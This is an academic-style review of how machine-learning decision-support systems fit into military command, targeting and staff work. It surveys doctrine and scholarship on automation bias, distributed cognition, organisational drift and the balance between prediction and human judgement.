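# Human Judgement and Machine Recommendations in Military Command

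## How military decisions are made and where software recommendations enter

Military decision-support systems are computer programs that give commanders and their officers information, rankings or proposed actions, and leave a person to act on them. Armed forces have used simple ones for decades. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed, and always returns the same answer for the same inputs. Newer systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its own rules from large collections of data. They can identify vehicles in satellite images, rank possible targets by priority or propose a plan of attack. An officer then accepts, changes or rejects the result.

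Researchers who study this arrangement worry that officers may accept the machine's advice too readily, or reject advice that would have helped them. Both concerns raise the question of who is deciding when a machine proposes and a human approves. Under military regulations, the human decides. It is harder to settle whether that fairly describes how the choice was made, and the answer depends a good deal on how armed forces made decisions before they had the software.

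### Command, control and the staff

Command is the legal authority an officer holds over subordinates, together with responsibility for what they do. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Conduct of Operations* (2025) describes it as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" and ties it to one accountable person. *ADP 6-0* (2019), the US Army's manual on the subject, states that only an individual can command, not an organisation or a headquarters. A commander may delegate authority to a subordinate but remains answerable for how the subordinate uses it. A program cannot share that responsibility because, as *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* points out, a court can convict and punish a commander but not a robot.

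Control is the system that carries a commander's decision to the troops and brings back news of the results. It includes orders, reports, boundaries between units and standard procedures. In *ADP 6-0* the US Army calls command more art than science and control more science than art, because control deals with things officers can measure, such as rates of movement, the consumption of supplies and the effects of weapons. Software that tracks fuel or plots positions helps with control, but a program that recommends whom to strike is involved in matters the Army treats as command.

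Commanders of all but the smallest units rely on a staff, the officers who gather information, write plans and issue orders on the commander's behalf. These officers do much of the work that outsiders imagine a general doing. Field Marshal William Slim, who led British forces in Burma in the Second World War, recalled that dozens of operation orders had gone out in his name, but that the only part he drafted himself was the intention, the paragraph stating what he meant to achieve. Commanders were approving other people's proposals long before there were computers, and a commander who approves a plan drafted by someone else may still have decided on it.

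Slim's habit fits mission command, a philosophy that most Western armies now profess, in which superiors state the intent and subordinates choose how to achieve it. The idea comes from nineteenth-century Prussia, where reformers had noticed that officers in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did.

### How a plan reaches the commander

A course of action is one proposed plan for a mission, and staff normally give the commander several to compare. Under NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for the Planning of Operations* (2026), the staff first analyse the mission, and the commander issues guidance, including the criteria for choosing among plans. The planning group then develops the courses of action and, if time permits, wargames them. In a wargame, officers play out a friendly action, the enemy's reaction and the counter-action, ideally against both the enemy's most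 likely plan and its most dangerous one. The game is meant to expose risks and opportunities, and NATO warns planners against taking the outcome as proof that a plan works or fails.

The group then compares the courses of action by scoring each against the commander's criteria. The commander chooses the form of the scores, which may be free text, words such as "good" and "bad", numbers or a rank order. The group recommends the plan most likely to succeed at a cost and risk the commander will tolerate. The commander can accept a plan in full, accept it with changes, merge two or more, or tell the staff to develop a new one, and should explain the choice.

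This procedure gives a commander several ways to check the staff's work. The criteria come first, so the commander has thought about what matters before seeing any answers. Comparing alternatives shows what each plan gives up. NATO also expects the commander to bring a personal estimate to the briefing, and its doctrine on operations suggests appointing a "red team" to attack the plan's logic, or an outside dissenter to counter groupthink among officers who have worked together too long. If a program instead supplies one finished plan, scored on criteria that a contractor chose, the commander still signs it but has lost most of these checks.

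The procedure is also slow and takes practice. In *Military Decision-Making Process*, Kuczynski (2023) writes that reports from US training centres consistently show commanders and staffs doing better when they have rehearsed it. The Center for Army Lessons Learned, which collects such reports for the US Army, adds that early errors cause more trouble as planning goes on. Likewise, if software makes a mistake when first sorting information, the mistake will carry into every plan officers build on it.

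### The targeting cycle

Targeting is the work of choosing targets, putting them in order and matching a suitable means to each. The means need not be a bomb, because NATO counts as a target any area, structure, object, person or group against which forces can use a lethal or non-lethal capability. (The United States defines the word more narrowly.)

A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the joint targeting cycle into six phases:

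1. The commander's objectives and desired end state.
2. Target development and prioritisation, in which analysts study possible targets and rank them.
3. Capabilities analysis, which asks what could produce the wanted effect on each.
4. The commander's decision and the assignment of forces.
5. Mission planning and execution.
6. Assessment of the results, which feeds the next round.

Some targets, such as a missile launcher that has just left its shelter, appear too late for the whole cycle. For these, forces use dynamic targeting, a shorter sequence inside the fifth phase: find, fix, track, target, engage, exploit, assess. Soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain. Fixing a target means establishing where and what it is. In a reservation to NATO's (2016) targeting doctrine, Italy placed positive identification at the fix step, before anybody chooses a weapon.

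The commander's decision is therefore only one of six phases. Nadibaidze and colleagues cite an estimate by Merel Ekelhof, who has studied military targeting, that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the work. By the time a strike reaches the person with authority to approve it, analysts have already decided what counts as evidence, which sites to consider and which to drop. Software that speeds up the analysts' work changes the decision even when the approval step stays the same.

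### Boyd's loop and the value of speed

John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel and fighter pilot, described decision-making in combat as a loop of four activities: observe, orient, decide and act. A pilot or a headquarters takes in information, works out what it means, chooses a course of action and carries it out, then starts again by observing the result. Most military writing about artificial intelligence uses this loop as its framework.

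In Boyd's argument for speed, each side's action changes the situation the other side is trying to understand. If one side completes its loop while the other is still interpreting the last move, the slower side responds to circumstances that no longer exist, and its next response is likely to be further out of date. If this continues, its decisions stop making sense as a whole. Armies have accepted this argument. In *ADP 6-0*, the US Army requires its forces to make and carry out effective decisions faster than the enemy, and warns that waiting for perfect intelligence can mean missing an opportunity. Another, more mundane motive is that sensors now collect far more than people can look at. By 2019, Nadibaidze and colleagues report, US drones over the Middle East had gathered more than four million hours of footage.

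Speed was only part of Boyd's idea. In his fuller version of the loop, orientation dominates the other three activities, because a person's experience, training and culture govern what they notice and which options come to mind. An officer who expects an attack reads an ambiguous radar track differently from one who does not. Johnson (2022), in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, argues on this basis against handing orientation to machines. This report uses the loop as a description, and focusing on its speed hides a practical difference in how that speed is gained. A program may speed up the loop by saving the hours an analyst spends searching through video, or by saving the minutes an officer would have spent doubting the result.

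### What software can do, and what it leaves to the human

Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, describe how a current system might be used throughout the sequence. Analysts ask it for targets in an area. It combines intercepted messages, satellite images and civilians' social media posts, and returns a ranked list with confidence levels, sources and estimates of harm to civilians. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options, and the system pairs aircraft with munitions. Then the target prepares to leave. The analyst asks for new options using only aircraft already overhead, and the system suggests a weapon with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of civilian harm. A commander and a military lawyer weigh that harm against the chance that the target escapes.

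The humans in this scene do several different jobs, and they are not equally hard to do well.

Filtering comes first, during observation. A program sorts incoming data and gives the analyst what seems relevant. The analyst usually cannot see what the program discarded, so catching a filtering mistake means going back through the raw data, which is the work the filter was meant to save.

Flagged objects are easier to check. The program marks a shape as a vehicle or a launcher, and if the image is clear and there is time to study it, a human can look at the same image and judge whether that one label is right. The check is much weaker when the label concerns something no image can show, such as a man's membership of an armed group inferred from his contacts.

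An officer given a ranked list of sites has to judge whether they are in the right order of importance, which requires knowing which factors the program considered and how much weight it gave each. The officer scrutinizes the top entries but may not check a site wrongly placed at number 60, and nothing in the list shows that a site is missing.

A machine-written plan combines dozens of judgements about terrain, timing, supply and the enemy. The commander can test it by wargaming or by asking for alternatives, but alternatives from the same program may share a faulty assumption. A staff officer can explain why a rival plan was rejected, and a program can produce an explanation too, but whoever reads it has to judge whether it describes how the program reached its answer.

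Software can draft the order once the commander has made a decision, a task that seems clerical and that staffs have always done. A person then checks that the text matches the commander's intent. This is manageable as long as the commander wrote the statement of intent, but if the software drafted that too, the reviewer has no independent standard to check the order against.

Nadibaidze and colleagues group the systems by whether they describe, predict or prescribe, and note that many do more than one. The grouping is useful because each function in turn involves the system more in the human's judgement. Like a description, a prescription can be wrong about the world, but it can also be wrong about what the commander should want. Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that even the modest functions matter, because the system narrows the options before the human chooses. Staffs do this too, so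 it is fairer to judge any such system by comparing it with a staff.

### Decision support, autonomous weapons and the loop

Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects targets and applies force without further human intervention. A decision-support system produces information, which can lead to harm only if a person acts on it. Governments have spent years debating autonomous weapons but much less time debating decision-support systems. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out that the Pentagon's main directive on autonomy in weapons does not cover these systems.

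The distinction between decision support systems and autonomous weapons is clear in principle but can blur in use. A support system may feed its output to a weapon, and an officer who approves every item within a few seconds contributes little more than a short delay. Nadibaidze and colleagues are wary of the word "support" because it implies that these systems improve human judgement.

The terms "in the loop" and "on the loop" describe how much a system depends on a person. A system with a human in the loop acts only if the person approves, while a system with a human on the loop acts unless the person stops it. The two differ in what happens if the person does nothing, and an armed force can change that without changing the software. For example, if a headquarters rules that crews will strike each listed target after 60 seconds unless an officer objects, it has moved that officer from in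 the loop to on the loop.

Commanders already use the second arrangement with people. Under mission command, as described in *ADP 6-0*, subordinates report what they intend to do and then do it unless their commander forbids it. Commanders accept this because they have trained with those subordinates and know roughly where their judgement fails. Evidence is needed to show whether an officer can know a program that well. Either phrase can apply even if the human didn't understand the proposal, had no time to think or didn't feel free to refuse.

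### Relying too much and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy warrants, instead of checking for oneself. It produces two kinds of error. A commission error is acting on wrong advice, as when a program labels a bus as a troop carrier and an officer orders a strike. An omission error is failing to act because the automation gave no prompt, as when the program misses a real troop carrier and the officer does not check the screen, where it is visible. Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject or discount machine advice that would have improved the decision.

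| | Human follows the advice | Human rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Sound reliance | Lost benefit; as a habit, algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Commission error; as a habit, automation bias | Sound correction |

Omission errors fit the table only if one counts the program's silence as advice that nothing is there.

One bad outcome does not prove a bias. Suppose a program makes 100 recommendations and 90 are right. An officer who follows them all makes ten errors. If careful checking would catch six of the bad recommendations but also lead the officer to reject three good ones, the total would fall to seven, and an officer who skipped the check relied too much on the program. If checking would catch the same six but lead the officer to reject eight good ones, the total would rise to twelve, and accepting everything was the better policy. A strike on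 a family's home and a launcher that gets away each count as one error here, though no commander would treat them as equal.

Armed forces want calibrated trust, which is reliance that rises and falls with the system's accuracy in the situation at hand. That accuracy is hard to judge because a program that recognises tanks well in the desert may do badly in a snow-covered town. An officer cannot tell from the program's average score how well it will do in the current situation.

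The table also turns the question of who is deciding into one that researchers can test. How often officers agree with a machine reveals little, because an attentive officer and an inattentive one will both approve nearly everything a very good system proposes. Their decisions differ only when the advice is wrong. If an officer would have approved a bad recommendation as readily as a good one, the approval made no difference to the outcome, regardless of who is responsible for it under the regulations.

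## Command as collective work: what sociology and organisation studies say

General Stanley McChrystal led US special operations forces in Iraq from 2003 to 2008, and his staff used to wake him for life-or-death decisions. King (2019) recounts in *Command in the Twenty-First Century* that this at first made McChrystal feel needed. Then he noticed that, unless he had followed the target the night before, he knew only what an officer had told him that morning. He decided he had become "a rubber stamp that slowed the process". His approval added little, even though his own staff had prepared the proposals.

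Sociologists and organisation researchers regard it as fairly ordinary for many people to share in a command decision. They study how a group reaches a decision through its tools, routines and division of labour, and they treat the commander's approval as one step in that work. If they are right, a program that writes recommendations is added to work that many people already share, and its effect depends on whose part of that work it changes.

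### From the general to the command team

Anthony King, a British sociologist, compares how generals commanded army divisions (formations of about 20,000 soldiers) between 1914 and 1991 with how they command them now. In the earlier period, a general with a small staff made nearly all the important decisions. King argues that "command collectives" of commanders, deputies, subordinates and staff have since replaced this individual style. He draws on histories of particular commanders and on interviews with officers, and covers only the American, British, French and German armies.

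In *The Twenty-First Century General*, King (2018) argues that command became collective because the job widened. A division on the Western Front in the First World War held at most three kilometres of line, and one at the end of the Cold War held about fifteen. In 2003 the enemy engaged the US 1st Marine Division along 90 miles of its advance on Baghdad. Divisions also had to coordinate aircraft, cyber operations, information campaigns and foreign contingents. One person could no longer make so many decisions about so many specialisms. The general still defines the mission but shares the work of managing it.

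Several of the generals King interviewed disliked the idea of collective command. David Petraeus told him that there is one commander and everyone else is in support. Rupert Smith, who led a British division in the 1991 Gulf War, accepted that the changes might be happening but said they shouldn't be. Freedman (2019) makes their objection more precise in *Command*, a review of King's book. He argues that commanders have always ordered people to give orders to others, so it is unclear why King calls this collective command and not delegation. If command were collective, he adds, nobody would answer for its mistakes. Freedman also doubts King's comparison of commanders from different periods. A divisional commander on the Somme in 1916 had little to do with politicians, while one in Bosnia in 1997 dealt with them constantly, so some of the change King sees may come from comparing two different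 jobs with the same title.

Klitmøller and Obling (2021), in *Collective Command*, object that King slides from describing how headquarters work to recommending how they should, and that he pays too little attention to power and conflict inside them. Software makes this conflict more important, because when two branches of a staff disagree about priorities, a machine's ranking gives one of them a new argument against the other. The size of headquarters may also be part of the problem. Freedman notes that a US divisional headquarters can hold 400 people, ten times the Second World War figure, and Jim Storr, a former British infantry officer, asked in a lecture reported in the Royal Signals Institution's *Something Rotten* (2026) whether headquarters have grown too large. If they have, collective command would be partly a way of coping with a problem that armies created.

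Even so, much of King's description survives. Four hundred people can shape a decision for which one of them is responsible.

King later extended the argument to data and AI in *Digital Targeting* (2024), which examines two operations. In the first, about 2,000 soldiers under a British engineer brigade helped Liverpool to test its population for COVID in late 2020. They put the first test sites wherever the council already had access. A two-person mapping cell then combined population density, health records and traces of the virus in waste water, and found that these sites had favoured affluent districts. The brigade sent mobile sites into poorer areas, aiming to place them within 800 metres of people's homes, measured along streets. The health service had at first resisted sharing its data with the army, and trust between the brigadier and the professor who ran the city's data system helped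 to overcome this. King concludes that the human teams mattered more than the AI, and perhaps more than the data.

The second operation was the US XVIII Airborne Corps' support for Ukraine in 2022. The corps set up a data cell, hired a civilian chief technology officer and relied on Palantir, a data-analysis company, for targeting software. King thinks the corps may have helped Ukraine find a Russian headquarters that General Valery Gerasimov was visiting on 1 May.

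Both cases show that armies reorganise around data, but they are weaker evidence of how officers treat machine recommendations. The Liverpool brigade did not routinely use machine learning, and much of the Ukrainian operation remains secret, so King had to reconstruct it partly from press reports. Neither account describes an officer deciding whether to believe a machine's recommendation.

King interviewed 123 insiders in the American, British and Israeli defence and technology sectors for *AI, Automation, and War* (2025), according to Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026). He again finds that AI is not replacing humans, and he rejects the fashionable phrase "human-machine teaming" because it puts tools on a level with people. Such interviews are good at showing who works with whom, but less good at showing how often people defer to a machine, since those who do so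 without noticing cannot report it.

### Thinking spread over people and instruments

For *Cognition in the Wild* (1995), the anthropologist and cognitive scientist Edwin Hutchins spent long periods aboard US Navy ships, recording how teams work together to find a ship's position near land. Two sailors, one on each side of the bridge, sight landmarks and report the bearings by telephone. A third writes them down and keeps time. A fourth draws each bearing as a line on the chart, and the ship lies where the lines cross. The team repeats this every few minutes.

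No sailor in the chain does the whole calculation. Some of it happens in the sighting instrument and some on the chart, where the map-maker did much of the work years earlier. Hutchins therefore treats thinking as something the team and its tools do together, an idea now known as distributed cognition.

The arrangement also catches errors. Three accurate bearings should cross at nearly one point. If they form a large triangle, the sailor at the chart knows that something is wrong. Senior navy navigators can often guess the cause, because they usually started out taking bearings themselves. A program that took the bearings and showed the ship's position as a dot on a screen might be more accurate, but it would remove the triangle and the junior job in which navigators learned what goes wrong.

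Hutchins also simulated groups of simple computer networks, each interpreting ambiguous evidence, and varied how strongly they influenced one another. When the networks communicated heavily from the start, they tended to settle on a shared interpretation and keep it despite contrary evidence. Groups whose members first worked alone for a while kept a wider variety of interpretations. If everyone in a headquarters reads the same machine-written assessment in the morning, their agreement an hour later is therefore weak evidence that the assessment is right.

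Navigation is an easy test of these ideas because a ship has one correct position, and the team soon discovers a mistake when it takes the next set of bearings. An officer who approves a strike on the wrong house may never learn of the error. Hutchins observed closely how a team detects errors, but we cannot use his observations to estimate how often a targeting staff would miss them.

### Lost slack and local habits

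Gene Rochlin, a political scientist at Berkeley, had studied flight operations on aircraft carriers before he wrote *Trapped in the Net* (1997), which compares computerisation in finance, aviation and the armed forces. He relies mainly on documents and published cases, including that of the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. He argues that organisations that handle danger well have a lot of slack: spare people, spare minutes, duplicate checks, and skills that staff acquire only by doing the work. Computers make this slack look like waste, so managers cut it. Performance improves for a time, but the organisation then finds that it can't work without the computer or tell when the computer is wrong.

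By this reasoning, a headquarters that buys planning software would be safest in its first year, while it still employs the planners who used to do the job by hand. Later, it might keep the same approval procedure but have nobody who can draft an alternative plan. However, Rochlin's evidence is weighted towards failures, and accidents that computers prevented leave few records. A commander could also use the hours saved to do more checking, but Rochlin's cases cannot show whether commanders do.

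Scott Snook, a US Army officer and organisation scholar, studied a single disaster in *Friendly Fire* (2000). On 14 April 1994, two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, while an American radar aircraft was controlling the area. Snook used the official investigation and other records to find out how trained people with working equipment had done this, and he found no single blunder large enough to explain it.

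Part of the answer is that the units' routines no longer matched the written plan. The helicopters habitually stayed on a radio frequency that the fighters did not use, and sent an identification code meant for a different zone. The controllers had grown used to leaving them alone. Each habit made sense to the unit that had it. Snook calls this slow separation of local practice from written procedure "practical drift". Units find drift hard to see because each assumes that the others still follow the rules, and this assumption does no harm until they must work closely together.

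Drift in the use of software would start with a rule that an analyst must check each recommendation against the original images. After some months of good recommendations, a busy shift checks one in three, and a neighbouring shift checks only the unfamiliar ones. The lawyer who reads the file and the commander both still assume a full check, so they examine the recommendation less closely than they otherwise would.

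Snook's account of the 1994 helicopter shootdown is persuasive, but nearly every workplace drifts and most never have such a disaster. Drift can even help. When the main compass failed on the ship Hutchins studied, the crew had to do extra arithmetic for every bearing, and after several dozen attempts they had found an efficient way to share it that nobody had designed. Neither Snook nor Hutchins offers a way to tell in advance whether an improvised routine will help or cause an accident.

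### Cheap prediction and the price of judgement

In *Prediction and Judgment*, Goldfarb and Lindsay (2022) argue from economics that machine learning should make good data and clear judgement more valuable. When something gets cheaper, people want more of whatever they use with it, as when cheap printers raise the demand for paper. Machine learning has made prediction cheap, and people use predictions together with data and judgement. By prediction, Goldfarb and Lindsay mean filling in missing information, including information about the present, such as whether the shape under a net is a rocket launcher. Their argument is a deduction, which they illustrate with military tasks.

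Georgia Tech, where Lindsay works, summarises their scheme as four components: data, prediction, judgement and action. Suppose a truck is parked under trees at the edge of a town. The data are drone images, a radio intercept and a record of earlier launches. A program uses these to predict a 90 per cent chance that the truck is a launcher. Judgement means weighing the harm of destroying a farmer's truck against the value of destroying a launcher. The action is to strike or to hold fire.

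Let *p* be the probability that the truck is a launcher, *G* the gain from destroying a launcher and *L* the harm of hitting a farmer. If the only choices are to strike now or never, striking is worthwhile on average when

*p* × *G* > (1 − *p*) × *L*, which is the same as *p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

Suppose two commanders have the same data and the same prediction, which gives a probability between 80 and 95 per cent that a strike would be right. The first thinks a wrong strike is four times as bad as a right one is good, which requires a probability above 80 per cent, and so decides to strike. The second thinks it is nineteen times as bad, which requires more than 95 per cent, and so holds fire. The program cannot determine which weighting is right, because that depends on what the commanders are trying to achieve and what they are willing to do for it.

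Suppose analysts working by hand could assess five trucks a day, and the program assesses 200. Either the commander makes this judgement 200 times, or someone sets a threshold once and the program applies it to every truck. Whoever sets the threshold is still making the judgement, but may do so months earlier, in an office, without thinking of it as a decision about killing anyone.

The example also shows a limit to the theory. If the program improved until it gave real launchers a probability of 99.9 per cent and farmers' trucks almost zero, both commanders would act alike on this question despite their different weightings. Better prediction can therefore make some judgements less valuable, but commanders would still need others, such as deciding what to do when a confirmed launcher is parked beside an occupied house.

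Goldfarb and Lindsay expect automation to work where the data are good and the aim is clear. Where the aim is clear but the data are poor, they warn of premature automation, in which a machine efficiently does the wrong thing. Where the data are good but the aim is difficult, they think people and machines should divide the work, and where both are lacking, people should decide. In war the data are often bad and the aims disputed, so they predict larger and more complicated organisations, with much friction and controversy, rather than rapid robotic campaigns. They also predict that enemies will attack both the data and the judgement. In the truck example, an enemy could build decoys or park real launchers next to schools. In *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), they had already called human judgement both "an organizational strength and a strategic liability".

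Their theory depends on being able to separate prediction from judgement, and Johnson thinks this will become harder. People under pressure hand over mental work to machines, and if the program displays only trucks above 80 per cent, a commander never considers the one at 70. The argument has another gap, because although easier prediction may well make careful judgement more valuable, an army will not necessarily provide more of it. A program that increases the number of decisions may also reduce the time available for each.

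### Orientation, trust and the demand for speed

Johnson's own case is also deductive. He combines Boyd's loop with Clausewitz and theories of complex systems, and uses historical examples as illustrations. He argues that machine learning finds patterns in past data, whereas an enemy reacts to what you do and tries to change the rules. For some situations, such as a nuclear crisis, there is hardly any past data, so a program would have to learn from simulations. For these reasons, he would leave orientation to humans.

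He is more original on mission command, which he thinks software will strain at both senior and junior levels. A general with a live picture of every platoon will be tempted to direct the platoons personally, and so become a "tactical general". Junior officers then get less practice at making decisions, which leaves them less prepared when jamming cuts the link to headquarters. Junior leaders whose local choices have large consequences, whom the Marine general Charles Krulak called "strategic corporals", must also judge how reliable the software is. Under pressure, they may reconfigure or ignore it in ways that clash with the rest of the force.

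Parts of Johnson's argument have dated since 2022. He writes of "static, pre-defined" algorithms, but newer systems can work through problems that were not in their training data. This weakens his claim about novelty but barely affects his worry about generals who interfere. A more serious problem is that almost any outcome would fit his predictions, because he expects both overbearing generals and overburdened corporals and says that how they will interact is an open question.

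Mission command already had problems before the software was introduced. The Strategy Bridge's *U.S. Army Mission Command at a Crossroads* (2019) describes an increasingly detailed style of command that conflicted with the army's doctrine, and Johnson quotes General Mark Milley, then the army's chief of staff, calling it "overly centralized, overly bureaucratic, and overly risk averse". A researcher who finds micromanagement in a headquarters that uses AI would need to know how much there was without AI.

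Ian Reynolds, a scholar of international relations, uses history to ask why American military thought equates speed with advantage. The belief was already present in the 1950s, when engineers built air-defence computers to gain minutes against Soviet bombers. Boyd spread his ideas through briefings from the 1970s onwards, and in the late 1990s advocates of "network-centric warfare" promised "speed of command". The belief persists in the Pentagon's plan to link sensors and headquarters across all the services, which, as Johnson reports, aims at a decision cycle faster than the adversary's.

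If armed forces have inherited the assumption that faster is better, that helps explain how they judge recommendation software. They can easily count the minutes saved, but a bad strike that an officer prevented by hesitating leaves no record, so the hesitation appears in the figures only as delay. The history of this assumption cannot show that it is false. Mobile launchers do drive away, and a headquarters that takes an hour to find one has lost it. But history can show that officers adopted speed as a general aim without asking, for each task, whether its benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

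### Whether software centralises or disperses authority

These accounts disagree about where authority will move. Rochlin expects it to move towards the centre, because linked computers need common standards and somebody at the centre writes them. Johnson's idea of the tactical general also suggests centralisation. Sjøgren and Obling (2026), in *Command and Control in Multi-Domain Operations*, discuss a contrary vision, "Command without Control", in which commanders steer a changing network of actors by aligning the actors' interests, even though they cannot control many of them.

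King thinks commanders share decisions more widely than they used to, but *Mission Command 2.0* (King, 2018) also finds that commanders at different levels now depend on one another so deeply that their decisions stay closely aligned. Local commanders still take initiative, but headquarters plans and coordinates it in advance. A general may see this as sharing power while a battalion commander feels that he is losing it. King also sees authority moving outside the chain of command, because a corps that cannot write its own algorithms depends on a firm that can.

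Recommendation software alone probably does not determine whether command becomes more or less centralised. Neads, Galbreath and Farrell (2021), in *From Tools to Teammates*, interviewed 17 Australian Army officers and one civilian expert, and treat command as a system in which equipment, tactics, procurement and military culture shape one another. They note that French tanks in 1940 were in many respects better than German ones, but French officers doubted that short-service conscripts could attack and so used the tanks defensively. An army that distrusts its junior officers may likewise use recommendation software to supervise them, while another may give its junior officers the same software so that they can act alone. Hill and Niemi (2017), in *The Trouble with Mission Command*, criticise mission command doctrine for starting with a preference for decentralising and giving officers no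 tools to work out where control should lie.

Some of the disagreement comes from treating authority as a single thing. In the truck example, a headquarters could let every company commander approve strikes and still set the 80 per cent threshold for all of them. That would disperse approval but centralise the judgement about how much harm to risk. If the headquarters simply kept the contractor's default, company commanders would still approve each strike, but no officer would have made that judgement. To find out which way authority has moved, a researcher would need to know who can change the threshold, who can see the trucks below it, and whether a captain can refuse to strike one above it without having to explain.

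## How the operator's role changes when software proposes

Recommendation software changes an intelligence officer's role from forming a judgement to reviewing one. Without the software, an officer looking at a drone image of a truck under trees has to think of what it could be, such as a launcher, a decoy or a farmer's truck, before choosing among the possibilities. That may mean going back through earlier footage or ringing a colleague who knows the district. With the software, the officer first sees "launcher, 90 per cent" and has to decide whether anything is wrong with that answer.

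An operator who reviews an assessment sometimes does better than one who writes it, because people grow attached to their own conclusions and someone new to a file may notice what its author missed. But the reviewer usually knows less. The author searched for alternatives and remembers which came close, while the reviewer sees one answer and has to think of others. The author also handled the raw data and may know, for example, that cloud hid a truck for half the morning. Bode (2025) notes in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* that the output of decision-support systems lacks the context people need to make sense of human behaviour. Reviewers also gradually lose practice at writing assessments, since an officer may review them for five years and write hardly any.

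The operator's role can change even when the software doesn't judge who is an enemy. Schwarz, in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control* (2021), describes ATLAS, a US Army project meant to let the crews of ground vehicles find and engage targets three times as fast as they can by hand. ATLAS lists "objects of interest", and the crew judges whether each one is hostile. An army engineer compared it to an extra soldier in the tank. The crew still makes the decision that matters in law, but if a vehicle is missing from the list, there may no longer be anyone looking for it.

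### Where the categories come from

A reviewer checks whether a case fits a category, such as "launcher" or "militant", and seldom asks who defined the category. In *Algorithmic Warfare and the Reinvention of Accuracy* (2020), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman disputes American claims of precision in counterterrorism strikes. These operations already relied on profiling, and Suchman thinks automated analysis can only make that worse. A summary of the article in Peace Science Digest attributes the problem to the criteria for deciding who counts as a threat, which were faulty before anyone automated them.

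Suppose analysts have labelled men as militants because they often phone a known commander. A program trained on those labels will pick out other men with the same calling pattern, including the commander's grocer. An officer who checks the phone records will find the calls, which confirms that the grocer fits the pattern but cannot show that men who fit it are fighters. Testing the program's accuracy against the same analysts' labels has the same flaw.

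Software can give a correct label for a bad reason. Schwarz cites an image program that told wolves from dogs by the snow in the background. Its makers had deliberately trained it badly to see whether people would notice. A reviewer who sees a wolf labelled "wolf" will approve the label without learning how the program labels animals when there is no snow.

Suchman's argument applies better to people than to equipment, since a tank remains a tank whatever analysts call it. The problem can also arise without software. In Vietnam, as Renic and Schwarz (2023) recount in *Crimes of Dispassion*, American forces treated anyone in a conical hat or loose black clothing as a potential enemy, and measured progress by counting bodies. A program does have one advantage over a soldier's hunch, because testers can run it on a thousand known civilians and count how many it flags. More sensors would help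 less. In *Imaginaries of omniscience* (2023), Suchman criticises the Pentagon's hope of complete, real-time "situational awareness". If the trouble lies in the categories, better coverage will not settle who the enemy is.

### The people between developer and user

Somebody also has to fit the program into a headquarters. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026), in *Integrators at war*, call the people who do this integrators. They include project managers, lawyers, systems engineers and specialists in how people use machines, and they tell developers what users need and users what the output means. The paper is about decisions to go to war, but a targeting cell needs the same work done. Someone has to make choices that affect every later review, such as whether the screen shows trucks identified with more than 60 per cent confidence or only those above 80, how many clicks it takes to reach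 the original image, and whether the program displays its uncertainty at all.

Users can push these choices in a bad direction. Müller and colleagues cite a 2003 American trial of a planning aid, in which officers kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the richer method the tool offered. An integrator who gives such officers a simple screen will please them but may remove what they need to catch a mistake. The integrator is also likely to be junior to the users, who can overrule or dismiss anyone who objects. Müller and colleagues worry that integrators will therefore keep quiet about risks.

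Müller and colleagues rely mostly on historical analogies. Before the Battle of Midway in 1942, for example, the Japanese navy reused codewords, which helped American codebreakers uncover its plan. Müller and colleagues blame this on poor integration, because nobody had taught the users to vary the words. The label is modern, but the case does show that a tool can fail because of how people use it. An earlier version of *Integrators at War* (2025) notes that people commonly blame failures on either "design faults" or "user error". Neither term accurately describes a failure that occurs because an integrator set a threshold too low.

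### Shared agency and everyday standards

Armed forces tend to describe machines as serving the people who direct them. A 2018 British defence paper, which Bode quotes, proposes assigning humans and machines the tasks each does best. Bode objects that combining them also creates new weaknesses. For instance, this division of labour gives people the job of watching a reliable machine for hours, which they do poorly.

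Bode proposes instead that agency, the capacity to make choices and act, is distributed between people and machines and arises from how they interact. Bode places ways of working along a spectrum according to how much room they leave for human choice. The same officers using the same program could move along it within a day, opening the original images on a quiet morning and approving from the summary during an attack. Bode suggests that armed forces map their own practices in this way. A large role for the machine may matter less when it sorts data than when it nominates targets.

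The spectrum has no units, so two researchers could place the same headquarters at different points and have no way to settle the disagreement. The phrase "machine agency" may also mislead, and Bode points out that people designed the machines and labelled the data. Even without the phrase, one can accept the practical point that the quality of a decision depends on how the officer and the program work together, which a description of either alone will miss.

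Bode also argues that where no regulation specifies how much human control is enough, everyday practice shapes the norm, or shared idea of what is appropriate. Operators of some air-defence systems have only seconds to authorise an engagement. If crews work that way for years, people in the service may come to accept a few seconds as enough for human control. In the drift that Snook found among the units in northern Iraq, local habits moved away from an unchanged written plan, whereas in Bode's account habits change what people think the written rule requires. American policy calls for "appropriate" levels of human judgement, and a service could satisfy that wording while coming to regard less judgement as appropriate. To show that this has happened, a researcher would need records of practice from at least two dates, and Bode's short policy paper doesn't attempt that.

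### Distance, routine and moral skill

Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, describes a "moral buffer", a layer such as a screen or an automated recommendation that lets people distance themselves from their actions. One example is a military mission-planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog. Another is APACHE, a hospital program that estimates when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant doctors to consult it, but Cummings fears that after a long run of good advice, overworked staff would let the score decide and could then tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support.

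Cummings supports the idea with Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments, in which participants believed they were giving another person electric shocks. When that person was remote, 35 per cent refused to go on, compared with 70 per cent when the person was nearby. But these figures measure the effect of distance, and an officer with recommendation software may be no farther from the target than one without it. A study of 29 male computer science students is more relevant. Interviewers found that the students held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors, though giving an opinion in an interview is very different from approving a strike.

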